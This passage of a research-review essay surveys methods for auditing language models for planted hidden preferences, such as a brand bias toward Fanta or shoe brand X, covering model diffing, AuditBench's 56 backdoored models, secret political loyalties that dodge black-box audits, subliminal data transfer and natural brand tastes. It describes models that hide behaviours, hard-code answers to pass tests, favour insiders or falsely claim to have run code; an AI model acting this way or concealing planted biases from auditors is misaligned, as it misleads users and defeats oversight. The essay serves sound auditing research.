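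One experiment does address honest training. Talaei and colleagues gave an owl model further training on maths problems, which raised its score on a maths test from 68.5% to 78.5%. Petri then found the owl preference in 28 of 30 sessions with the cartridge. But maths training probably has little consistent effect on which animals or drinks a model mentions, so training on product reviews would be a harder test.

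Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, measured false alarms directly, though for a coding backdoor. A script compares the weights of a very small model before and after fine-tuning and lists the tokens that the change affects most. A language model then reads this list and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. Even with this low false-alarm rate, about 26 of every 27 flagged models would be clean if only one model in a thousand had a backdoor.

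The brief had a large effect. When it described the hidden change as intended, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47. Someone auditing for brand preferences also needs to know which changes were intended. A shift toward a brand would be unremarkable in a model that the brand's owner openly commissioned for its own shop, but suspicious in one sold as a neutral adviser.

### Does the auditor need to know the topic?

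Talaei and colleagues claim that without knowing the topic, "no detection method can reliably surface a stealth preferential bias". Taken literally, this rules out their own method, which doesn't use the topic. They presumably mean earlier methods, but even that narrower claim seems too strong, at least for brands.

An auditor who knows only that the preference concerns a product can test the 42 categories in *How Language Models Learn Taste*. With a Bonferroni correction for ten brands per category, distinguishing a 50% rate from an assumed 5% rate takes roughly 33 answers per category, or about 1,400 from each model. Testing every animal, politician and opinion this way would take far longer, so the claim is more plausible for preferences in general than for commercial ones.

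Repeating the agents' audits would probably work too. If Petri names Fanta in a third of independent sessions, it has a 98% chance of naming it at least once in ten. Talaei and colleagues reject acting on any single positive session because of findings like the one about nuclear energy. By the same arithmetic, that finding would turn up at least once in 94% of ten-session audits. But the owner also has the base model and can ask both models new questions about Fanta and nuclear energy. Their answers would differ greatly on Fanta, but should not differ on nuclear energy if the agent's conclusion came from the conversation or from a tendency that the base model shares.

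### Traces in activations, outputs and weights

Other researchers have found hidden preferences by looking inside models, without knowing the topic in advance. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a fine-tuned model and its base on the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in their activations. They translated this average into words, and also added a scaled-up version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations, which made its answers drift toward the subject of its training. Altered this way, a model with a hidden preference for cats began writing about a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

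An agent that received these results identified the cat preference without asking the model any questions. Across 33 models with various planted behaviours, an agent with the results and five questions identified the broad subject for 91% of the models, while an agent that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. This is good evidence against the claim that no method works unless the auditor already knows the topic, though only one of the 33 models had a planted preference of this kind. Talaei and colleagues also selected their model because its preference did not show in answers to unrelated questions, whereas Minder and colleagues did not select theirs on that basis. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, also isolated the internal features behind planted behaviours in ten models, including one with a transferred preference.

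The traces are strong partly because the training was narrow. If every training example shares one subject, the model can do slightly better by representing that subject all the time, even when it is irrelevant. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, and that broad chat training left few or none. In one model, the mixing also weakened the planted facts. A company that fine-tunes a shopping assistant would normally use varied data, so the assistant's brand preference might leave a much fainter trace than the love of cats did.

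*Diff Mining* works better when the training is diluted. It compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token, again on ordinary text, and counts which tokens fine-tuning raises most often. In a 70-billion-parameter model trained to have 52 biases and to conceal them, the top tokens pointed to at least a third of the biases. For instance, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one of the biases involved adding chocolate to recipes. The choice of text matters, since Spanish text revealed a bias that applied only to answers in Spanish. Product reviews would be a sensible choice for a brand audit.

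An auditor can compare a fine-tuned model's weights with its base's without running any text. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses this difference to reveal hidden behaviour when the training data is unavailable. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested weight, activation and output comparisons on five backdoored models, and none held up against every attempt at evasion. Its clean control models were trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in these controls, so in those cases the methods had detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. The equivalent control for Fanta would be a model trained on the same soda questions with unbiased answers.

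An owner without the base model has fewer options. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends internal comparison to models with different architectures, so a competitor's open model could serve as the reference. But the two models might differ on many brands even if nobody planted a preference. Someone who can see only the models' answers can have a language model read both sets and describe the differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that this did about as well as a method based on internal features.

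### Reading the training data

An owner who has the training data can search it for "Fanta" to catch invented conversations praising the drink, but the model may have the preference even if the search finds nothing. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model's preferences can pass to another model through training data unrelated to them, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) conclude in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard auditing of the data would miss the signal that carries the preferences.

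Tracing the preference back to individual training examples doesn't reliably solve the problem either, according to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). Records of where the data came from may be more useful. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) suggests keeping such records and testing the model that generated the data, since that model has the preference too. It also notes that the evidence for such transfer is limited to pairs of the same model, with mixed results across different models. Researchers dispute how general the effect is, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, one method of fine-tuning.

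Egan and colleagues offer a way to use the data without knowing what to search for. The auditor needs several datasets generated by the same model, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base on each. What the copies learn about maths or coding varies from one dataset to the next, while a hidden preference of the generating model should change every copy in much the same way. The method therefore looks for the direction of change in the weights that is large on average and varies little:

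û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and S measures how the changes vary between datasets. Exaggerating the change along û made hidden animal preferences appear in answers about other things. However, the formula always returns some direction, and Egan and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the direction is a preference. The method also relies on the assumption that the preference is unrelated to the tasks, which is more plausible for owls and arithmetic than for a shoe brand and shopping conversations.

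### Tilts too faint to amplify

Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that their method might miss a very weak preference, but add that such a small deviation is "unlikely to alter downstream behavior in the first place". This is roughly true for one user. If someone asks a shopping assistant ten relevant questions a year, a one-percentage-point tilt would change one recommendation per decade.

Even a small tilt can be profitable for the seller because the assistant answers so many questions. If it answers 100 million relevant questions a year, a tilt of one percentage point adds a million recommendations of X. If one in fifty of those leads to the sale of a $100 pair of shoes, X gains $2 million in sales. Talaei and colleagues open their paper with the concern that biased models can steer outcomes "at scale".

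The experiments don't show whether the method would find a tilt as small as five percentage points. On a relevant question, the divergence that the cartridge learns to reduce is about 0.006 when a brand goes from 30% to 35%, and 0.83, or about 140 times as large, when Fanta goes from an assumed 5% to 50%. The cartridge trains on unrelated text, where both signals would be weaker, but the other effects of fine-tuning would presumably still be much more likely to hide the smaller tilt. This fits the theory, which predicts strong amplification when other changes mask a strong preference, and little or none when the preference itself is weak.

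An auditor who guesses the right product and counts enough answers can measure a tilt that is too faint for the cartridge to reveal. Counting is also necessary when amplification succeeds, because the cartridge changes the size of the preference. It raised the Fanta rate from 50% to 80% on Llama and lowered it from 82% to 72% on Qwen3. The owner can use the amplified model to learn which brand to ask about, then measure the tilt by comparing the suspect model with its base.

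## Two audits of hidden behaviours, from broad habits to narrow triggers

Petri missed the Fanta preference in two thirds of its sessions with the suspected model. Two larger studies help explain why an auditor who can only talk to a model finds some hidden behaviours and misses others. The first uses one automated agent to audit all 56 AuditBench models. The second, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), studies a single kind of behaviour and varies how much the auditor knows in advance.

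### One agent and 56 models

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a forerunner of AuditBench, used human auditors. Teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of the four teams found its hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. People can audit a given model this way only once, because afterwards they know the answer. A software agent starts afresh each time, so researchers can run it on many models and compare auditing tools.

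The 56 models cover 14 behaviours, with four versions of each. All are variants of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and they answer as PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company called Nexus Research. Each audit has four steps:

1. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, receives instructions to find the planted behaviour. It can write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the suspect. In most audits it also has one extra tool.
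2. It carries on until it has written 25,000 tokens, or roughly 19,000 words. The suspect's replies don't count towards this limit.
3. It narrows its findings to ten guesses.
4. Another language model, which knows the planted behaviour, marks the audit as a success if any of the ten guesses describes it.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran this audit 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. With only plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

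Allowing ten guesses makes the scoring generous, because nine of them can be wrong. If the planted behaviour were a preference for one brand of running shoe, an agent that knew the category could probably succeed by listing the ten biggest brands, without asking any questions. A list of ten is still useful to an auditor who can test it. Comparing the suspect model's rate for each of ten shoe brands with its twin's takes about 2,330 answers from each model after a Bonferroni correction, versus 1,370 for one brand.

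Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the 35.5% doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include clean models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that sabotaged Anthropic without concealing it, and flagged neither of two clean ones. But two is a small sample, and an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still have a one in four chance of clearing both.

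### Behaviours that show everywhere and behaviours that wait for a context

The self-promoting PRISM-4 praises itself during ordinary tasks. When asked to summarise an article about AI models, it may describe PRISM-4 more favourably than the article did. The agent reliably found this behaviour through plain questioning. It also found flattery and attempts to form an emotional bond. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that these three behaviours appear in nearly every response.

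Other models behave normally until the conversation involves a particular subject or user. One gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else as usual. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Plain questioning often fails to bring out either behaviour, in which case the agent can't identify it.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) counted how often AuditBench models show their hidden behaviours in answers to ordinary chat requests. The rates ran from about 0.01% for favouritism towards Anthropic's staff to over 80% for flattery. At those rates, two requests have at least a 96% chance of producing some flattery, but an auditor would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the favouritism at least once, by the same 3/f rule that applies to a rare trigger.

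However, an auditor doesn't have to ask ordinary questions. The success rates Sheshadri and colleagues report for individual behaviours suggest that the auditor's choice of questions matters at least as much as how often users would encounter a behaviour.

| Behaviour | Plain chat | With an extra tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholds help from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 audits | 37 of 64, with Petri's summaries |
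| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with Petri's summaries |
| Expresses scepticism about specific AI laws (one version) | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16, when the model wrote users' messages |
| Gives only praise to Anthropic's researchers (two versions) | Rarely | 31 of 32, when the model wrote users' messages |

The first behaviour appears only when a user might harm an animal, yet plain questioning found it in 94% of audits. Presumably an agent looking for unusual values soon thinks of animals. It seems much less likely to think of claiming to work for Anthropic.

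Petri expands short instructions, called seeds, into long conversations. As an extra tool in AuditBench, the agent could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations Petri had already held with the suspect. The standard seeds mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so they suit some behaviours much better than others. Overall, the agent did slightly worse with the summaries (30.9%) than without them (35.5%), and Sheshadri and colleagues observed agents relying on the summaries instead of exploring. They used the first version of Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios and makes the conversations more realistic, so a model is less likely to recognise a test.

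The tool in the last two rows of the table makes the audited model write the user's messages instead of its own replies. The model that favours Anthropic's staff kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as users from several AI companies, and the favouritism became obvious. A shopping model that tilts its recommendations only for marathon runners might likewise invent users who mention marathons. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this technique, but an owner who holds the weights can use it.

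A broad behaviour can also be too weak to detect. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3 14B, a much smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote questions to bring out each behaviour. A model passed if it showed the behaviour in more than half of its answers and the lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over the base model exceeded 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. Flattery failed, although the agent had found it easily in the larger models. Self-promotion and loyalty to Russia, the two behaviours that most resemble a commercial preference, also failed.

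Sheshadri and colleagues had found that the Qwen models do display their behaviours, so the result depends partly on which questions were asked and how the answers were marked. But such a check would reject any small bias. It would reject a rise from 30% to 35%, for example, because 35% is less than half of answers and the 5-point gap is only a quarter of what Kane and colleagues required.

### Finding evidence and forming a hypothesis

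The most successful tool, at 58.0%, drops the chat format and has the suspect continue raw text. A helper model writes 20 or 100 different openings at a time, and the agent reads how the suspect continues them. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the technique did no better than plain chat. Agents tend to abandon unfamiliar tools early. For example, agents given a tool that makes the suspect write users' messages typically tried it five to ten times and then went back to chatting.

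The 58.0% figure averages very different results. The tool succeeded in 87% and 83% of audits on two of the four versions of each behaviour, so it averaged about 31% on the other two. The versions differ in how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour, and an outside auditor wouldn't know which version a suspected model resembled.

Even with good evidence, the agent often failed to name the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the evidence separately by telling a language model the true behaviour and asking whether each piece of a tool's output pointed to it. That is much easier than the agent's task, because the agent has to think of the behaviour first. One PRISM-4, for example, "solves" impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the visible tests expect. A tool that labels patterns in the model's activations returned labels about the input and output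 formats of competitive programming problems. These labels are a strong hint to anyone who already knows the behaviour, but they led the agents to ask general questions about puzzles and code rather than look for the trick.

Some evidence was also false. One tool alters the audited model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. Agents with this tool followed these false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of audits. Sheshadri and colleagues think agents may get better at using such tools as the underlying models improve, and Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025.

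### Quirks that the base model already had

None of AuditBench's 13 sets of tools includes the base model, so the agent has to judge what is odd about the suspect model by its own idea of how an assistant normally behaves. Sheshadri and colleagues used the base model only to confirm that each planted behaviour had become stronger. They didn't remove the quirks that the base model already had. An agent can therefore report a real fault that nobody planted and have it scored as a wrong guess.

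Some of these inherited quirks resemble the planted ones. When Prasanna and colleagues pressed the unmodified base model to name a goal, 9% of its answers matched the planted wish for emotional attachment and 6.5% matched self-promotion. The model often made up a goal, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. One such answer from a suspected model would therefore prove very little. An auditor would have to ask the base model the same questions and compare the rates.

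### A loyalty that appeared only when auditors had a name

Lamerton and Roger audited seven models with a hidden loyalty to one unnamed politician. The models behave like ordinary assistants unless a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, in which case they encourage the user. The loyalty appeared in 56% to 77% of conversations that met these conditions, depending on the model.

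Lamerton and Roger used five fixed tests. In one, they asked the model directly whom it serves; in two, they supplied the beginning of its reply; in another, they had it continue raw text; and in the last, they let it write both sides of a conversation. Each test had ten prompts, and they ran each prompt three times, for a total of 30 answers per test and model. They repeated the tests with prompts that reflected five levels of knowledge.

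| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any test and model |
| --- | --- |
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The conditions that bring out this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not the conditions | 17% |
| Both the name and the conditions | 33% |

The first three rows cover 3,150 answers, none of which revealed the loyalty. Knowing the conditions didn't help when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured. Once the auditor had the name, 31 of 1,050 answers (about 3%) revealed the loyalty. The highest rate was 17%, or 5 of 30 answers to direct questions put to one model. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%, and even this range is too narrow because each prompt appears three times.

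These are rates per answer. If one answer in six reveals the loyalty, ten answers have an 84% chance of including at least one that does. The auditor would still have to recognise it, which is hard because models under this kind of pressure often invent secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it gave the right politician, conditions and behaviour. They also reviewed by hand every answer that an automatic marker had accepted, and rejected about a third. A real auditor could not check answers this way without already knowing the loyalty.

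Naming the politician in a question might also influence the model's answer, but that alone doesn't explain the detections. The unmodified base models were given the same prompts, and none of their answers matched on all three points.

### Why the auditors tried other names

Petri's conversations were harder to interpret. Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the name and the conditions, then labelled 20 conversations per model by hand. The smallest model with the loyalty appeared loyal in 40% of its conversations, compared with 70% for the unmodified model of the same size. A small model that goes along with extreme requests will look loyal to whichever politician the conversation is about.

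Lamerton and Roger used a name swap to separate a loyalty from general compliance. They repeated the audit on a larger model with four other politicians in place of the true beneficiary. With the conditions known, the fixed tests found apparent loyalty in 18% of 50 answers about the true beneficiary and in 4% to 8% of answers about the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but the plausible ranges overlap, since the true rate could be as low as 10% for the beneficiary and as high as 19% for one of the others. Petri's scores also set the beneficiary apart on three of its four scales, but only when Petri was given the conditions.

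The choice of alternative names also matters. One of the seven models was less selective than the rest and showed the same behaviour towards other politicians in about 19% of comparable conversations, mostly towards those who resembled the beneficiary. The counts ranged from 0 of 11 conversations for one politician to 9 of 17 for another. An auditor who had compared the beneficiary only with very different politicians would have mistaken a partial loyalty to a type of politician for loyalty to one person.

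An auditor of the tilted shopping agent faces the same choice. If the agent recommends X more often than its twin does, it might have learned to prefer cushioned shoes in general, in which case X's closest rivals should gain too. If they don't, that explanation becomes much weaker. Comparing X with hiking boots would not help, because X would gain on them under either explanation.

### The cost of searching without a name

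An auditor who knows neither the beneficiary nor the conditions can, in principle, test every combination. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 Petri conversations per combination, so 100 politicians and 100 conditions would take 200,000 long conversations. They consider this impractical for even a moderately broad list and recommend starting with the most likely candidates.

Searching for a favoured brand is cheaper, because one open question about running shoes tests every shoe brand at once. But an auditor who suspects that the tilt appears only for certain users, such as marathon runners, beginners or people with flat feet, has to repeat the question posing as each of them. The table below assumes a tilt of five percentage points from a 30% baseline, ten brands in each of 42 categories, half a cent per answer and a Bonferroni correction for the number of comparisons.

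| What the auditor has to search | Comparisons | Answers from each model | Cost for two models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One brand, all users | 1 | 1,370 | $14 |
| All brands, all users | 420 | 162,000 | $1,620 |
| One brand, 100 kinds of user | 100 | 327,000 | $3,270 |
| All brands, 100 kinds of user | 42,000 | 24 million | $239,000 |

Knowing the beneficiary reduces the work in the last search by a factor of about 70. It doesn't help when the condition is missing from the auditor's list, as an arbitrary trigger phrase will be. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors can be undetectable to any auditor with realistic computing power.

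### Testing a guess without the trigger

An auditor who can fine-tune the suspect may be able to test a guess about the behaviour without ever finding the trigger. Kane and colleagues do this by training the suspect on blatant examples of the guessed behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable numbers to change, usually between 3% and 25%. Their idea is that a model which already has the behaviour in some contexts needs less change to show it in all of them. They measure

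R = e(p) / e(1)

Here e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training with a share p of the numbers, and e(1) is the same score after training with all of them. An R close to 1 means the limited training was enough. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour, so the auditor has to try several values and compare the suspect with a control.

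Kane and colleagues first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of probing question couldn't distinguish these models from clean controls, but the limited training could. It also distinguished the base model from the seven AuditBench models that had passed their check. The researchers then tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5% of the numbers free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

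The method looks useful for the backdoored shopping agent. Its owner could train one copy of the agent on conversations that push X and other copies on conversations that push rival brands, then do the same with the base model. If the agent learned to push X unusually quickly but learned to push the rivals at a normal rate, X would be the likely beneficiary, even if nobody found the trigger phrase. But the triggers in these experiments were meaningful situations, and a random phrase might leave less for the training to build on. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

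It is much less promising for the tilted agent. Both the agent and its twin already recommend X about a third of the time, so both would probably learn to push X at nearly the same speed.

### What carries over to brands

Lamerton and Roger's auditors did better when they were given a name, and an auditor looking for brand bias can often name a likely brand. A shopping assistant's bias would most likely benefit the company that trained it, that company's commercial partners, or a supplier of the training data that also sells products. Choosing the brand in advance also helps with attribution. If an auditor picks X because its owner prepared the fine-tuning data, and then finds a bias towards X but not towards similar brands, that is better evidence of a commercial motive than finding X at the top of a search through 420 brands. Honest fine-tuning will also shift the assistant's preferences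 for some of those brands, and an auditor can probably find a business connection for a few of them after the fact.

Shopping questions are also much easier to write than questions that expose a political loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's auditors needed the model either to describe its loyalty or to encourage an extremist. A brand auditor only has to count how often the model recommends X.

Inspecting the training data probably carries over less well to brand preferences. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they were. In one dataset, five of the seven conversations that got the top rating were planted. In two others, the figures were three of five and one of three. The planted conversations stood out because they encouraged extreme acts. A conversation that recommends a good running shoe to someone who asked for one contains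 nothing concerning for a monitor with the same instructions to flag.

The biggest difference is that neither study planted a small tilt between reasonable products. A single answer can expose a model that fakes its test results or encourages violence, and both audits consist largely of looking for such an answer. No single answer would expose the tilted shopping agent. Asked 50 questions about running shoes, it would recommend X about 17 or 18 times, compared with about 15 times for its untilted twin. An auditing agent reading those 50 conversations would have no reason to list X among its ten guesses, so neither the 35.5% nor the 58.0% is a good guide to its chances of finding a tilt.

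An auditing agent could do the counting itself. The AuditBench tools that write prompts in batches send up to 100 at a time, so 14 batches would collect the 1,370 answers needed to detect the tilt. The agent would also need a way to tally the brands and a second model to answer the same questions, but AuditBench doesn't provide a second model.

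## Brand tastes that nobody planted

An auditing agent with a second model could compare the suspect with it, but the second model would have brand preferences too. Language models most often answer Nike when they have to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when they have to pick one for the user. This is a natural brand preference, which arises from ordinary training without anyone intending it, and an auditor could easily mistake it for a planted one.

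### Naming a brand and picking one

*How Language Models Learn Taste* compares four ways of asking about the same 42 product categories. For running shoes, the first three are "Name a running shoe brand", "Choose a running shoe brand" and "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?", each with an instruction to reply with the name only. In the fourth, the model answers the recommendation request freely, usually with a list, and is then asked "Which one would you pick?" The study put each question to 102 models several times in the autumn of 2026.

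| Question | Answers that match the model's own usual answer to "Name" | Categories, out of 42, where the models' top brand differs from the one they most often name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | 89% | 0 |
| Choose | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend, then pick | 31% | 26 |

Chance can't explain the 26 changes, because both halves of the naming answers had the same top brand in every category. The top brand changed from Chrome to Firefox, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from Walmart to Aldi. The models also shifted toward the same brands. On each of the last three questions, which were different ways of asking for a judgment, one brand received 60% to 69% of the answers in an average category.

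Models usually keep the market leader on their list of recommendations. The brand a model itself named appeared in 83% of its recommendations but was its final pick only 31% of the time. When the brand was on the list, the model picked it 37% of the time, not much more than the 30% expected from a random draw. Audits could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Nike depending on whether they count mentions or final picks.

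### Where the preference enters

Most developers train a model in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The version studied here is direct preference optimisation (DPO). A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards good answers.

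Three open training pipelines publish a copy of the model after each stage, so the study could test when the picks changed. It gave every copy the same list of three brands, including the one that the 102 models most often name and the one they most often pick. It asked which the model would pick, started the reply with "I'd pick" and read off the probability of each brand. For running shoes, the measure is Brooks's share of the probability that goes to either Brooks or Nike:

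P(Brooks) / (P(Brooks) + P(Nike))

The table gives the average over the 26 categories where the named and picked brands differ. Each list was shown in two orders because base models favour whichever brand comes first.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during preference training (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
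| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

Reinforcement learning changed little after that. Tulu's base model already had some of the preference. It completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, but completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10.

The evidence that the shift occurs is stronger than the evidence for which training stage causes it. All three pipelines come from one lab and share much of their recipe. When OLMo 3 7B wrote out its picks, the preferred brand's share barely moved during preference training (34% to 36%) and rose to 42% only after reinforcement learning. An earlier study by the same author, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), found that supervised fine-tuning moved answers the most towards those of other models on questions such as "Name a tree." An auditor shouldn't assume that natural preferences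 always arise at the same stage.

### Judge models as a possible source

The preference data can't have taught these picks directly, because it hardly mentions brands. A search of OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs for shopping advice in the 26 categories found the brand the model later favoured in three of the better answers and one of the worse ones. Preferences also shifted for things without a brand. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 67% after preference training, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

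The study's proposed explanation is the influence of judge models, the language models that decide which of two answers is better. Tulu 3 is the simplest test case because GPT-4o alone rated all its preference data. For categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the base model's favourite, the study had Tulu pick from a list containing both. Preference training moved Tulu's pick towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14).

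That result is suggestive, but models from different companies favour many of the same brands, so Tulu may have moved towards a common favourite that GPT-4o also recommends. The study also had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. OLMo 3 has no single judge. In half its pairs, the preferred answer is simply the one from Qwen 3 32B, and the other comes from a much smaller model. The two OLMo models moved −4 and +3 points relative to Qwen's favourite brands, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Yet their picks shifted more than Tulu's did in the main test, so copying one judge's favourites can't be the whole explanation.

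It is at least possible for a taste to pass through comparisons that never mention it. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, demonstrated this with lists of numbers:

1. A student model writes five number sequences in reply to each prompt.
2. A judge, which is another copy of the same model, computes how much more likely each sequence becomes if its system prompt tells it that it loves cats.
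3. The sequence with the largest increase becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest becomes the rejected answer.
4. The student trains on these pairs.

Afterwards the student's preference for cats was higher than a control model's, and reversing the labels lowered it. The effect was much weaker for pandas, and the main experiment used the judge's probabilities instead of asking it which answer was better. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to judges that give scores during reinforcement learning. It trains two students under judges with different favourite animals and compares them, so changes common to both, such as learning the answer format, cancel out. The same design would suit a brand audit if the auditor could rerun the preference training with a second judge.

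Searching the preference data for "Brooks" might turn up almost nothing, whether the brand preference arose naturally or someone planted it by choosing a biased judge.

### The advantage of a familiar name

Product details can weaken these preferences. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested three commercial models on lists of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand, such as CeraVe, and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients. The models recommended the known brand in all 670 valid trials.

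Chu and Hou then put the known brand against one invented rival and gradually improved the rival. Averaged across the three models, the rival won half the comparisons once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher, an interpolated estimate. A price discount of 7.3% or 1.6 times as many reviews had the same effect. But the models differed widely. With an advantage of about 0.1 stars, the rival won 92% of comparisons on GPT-4o-mini and 83% on Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% on Claude Sonnet. Claude chose it at most 42.5% of the time at any rating advantage tested.

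The models might have been avoiding names they had never seen rather than favouring CeraVe. Chu and Hou reject this explanation because the extra rating a rival needs is small and varies by brand. In a follow-up test, the rival needed 0.13 extra stars against Anker cables but only 0.07 against Duracell batteries. Those results rule out a strong penalty that applies equally to every unknown name, but not a weak one, which would also decide the choice when everything else is equal.

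Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, help separate the two explanations. They gave four models 24 Italian shopping questions with five product pages each, and changed the names on one page but kept the rest of its text. The page ranked 3.21 on average under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, where 1 is best. But when they compared the page under two other real brands, the more popular one ranked only 0.05 places higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The less popular one still ranked 0.19 places above the invented brand. This suggests that an unfamiliar name is a disadvantage, but that extra popularity adds little once a brand is familiar.

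Fame matters more when the model has to supply the brand names itself. In a separate test of 19,200 answers, Monaco and colleagues found that a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred. Letting the models search the web made almost no difference.

A name swap should therefore replace X with another real brand about which the model has learned roughly as much. If the auditor uses an invented brand, almost any established brand will appear to have a planted advantage.

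An audit also needs a comparison for dominated choices, because models can make them without a planted preference. Claude picked the known brand over an otherwise identical rival with a slightly higher rating 78% of the time, although nobody suggests that CeraVe paid for this. Simple mistakes can also produce such choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models several listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to choose the higher-rated listing in 71.7% of trials.

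Larger quality gaps give clearer evidence. When the invented brand in Chu and Hou's study had better specifications throughout, the three models chose the known brand only about 3% of the time. If a shopping agent often recommended X over a brand with better specifications throughout, but did not do the same for X's well-known rivals, a planted preference would be a much better explanation.

### A difference between two versions

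If honest training can move a brand this much, an increase since the previous version is weak evidence of planting. The pipeline test measured how two brands split the probability between them, and that split changed by 11 to 24 points. If Nike and Brooks together account for half of all shoe recommendations, those changes would amount to 5.5 to 12 points of the total, and even the smallest would be larger than a planted tilt of five points. But the test concentrated on categories where finished models tend to change their answer, so the average category probably moves less.

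Updates to commercial models can have larger effects. Allouah and colleagues were testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview in a mock online shop when Google replaced it with the finished Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they repeated the test with the same products and prices, the Fitbit Versa's share of purchases fell by 25.1 percentage points and a Kenmore washing machine's fell by 25.6. These were among the largest changes, but a small planted preference would still be hard to pick out among all the changes the update caused. Two other models that had not been updated responded to prices, ratings and page position in much the same way two months later.

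A change in a brand's recommendation rate between versions is weak evidence of planting. Suppose updates without planting move the rate up or down in a bell-shaped pattern, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and planting adds 5 points. A rise of 5 points is then only 1.13 times as likely with planting as without it, so an auditor who initially thought planting 1% likely should raise that to about 1.1%. A rise of 25 points would be about three times as likely with planting, which would raise the auditor's estimate to only about 3%. Asking the assistant more questions would measure the rise more precisely but wouldn't make its cause any clearer.

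Comparing a suspect model with its base model raises the same difficulty. The Fanta experiment largely avoided it because the researchers planted a very strong preference and knew which brand it favored.

### Comparing a model with its competitors

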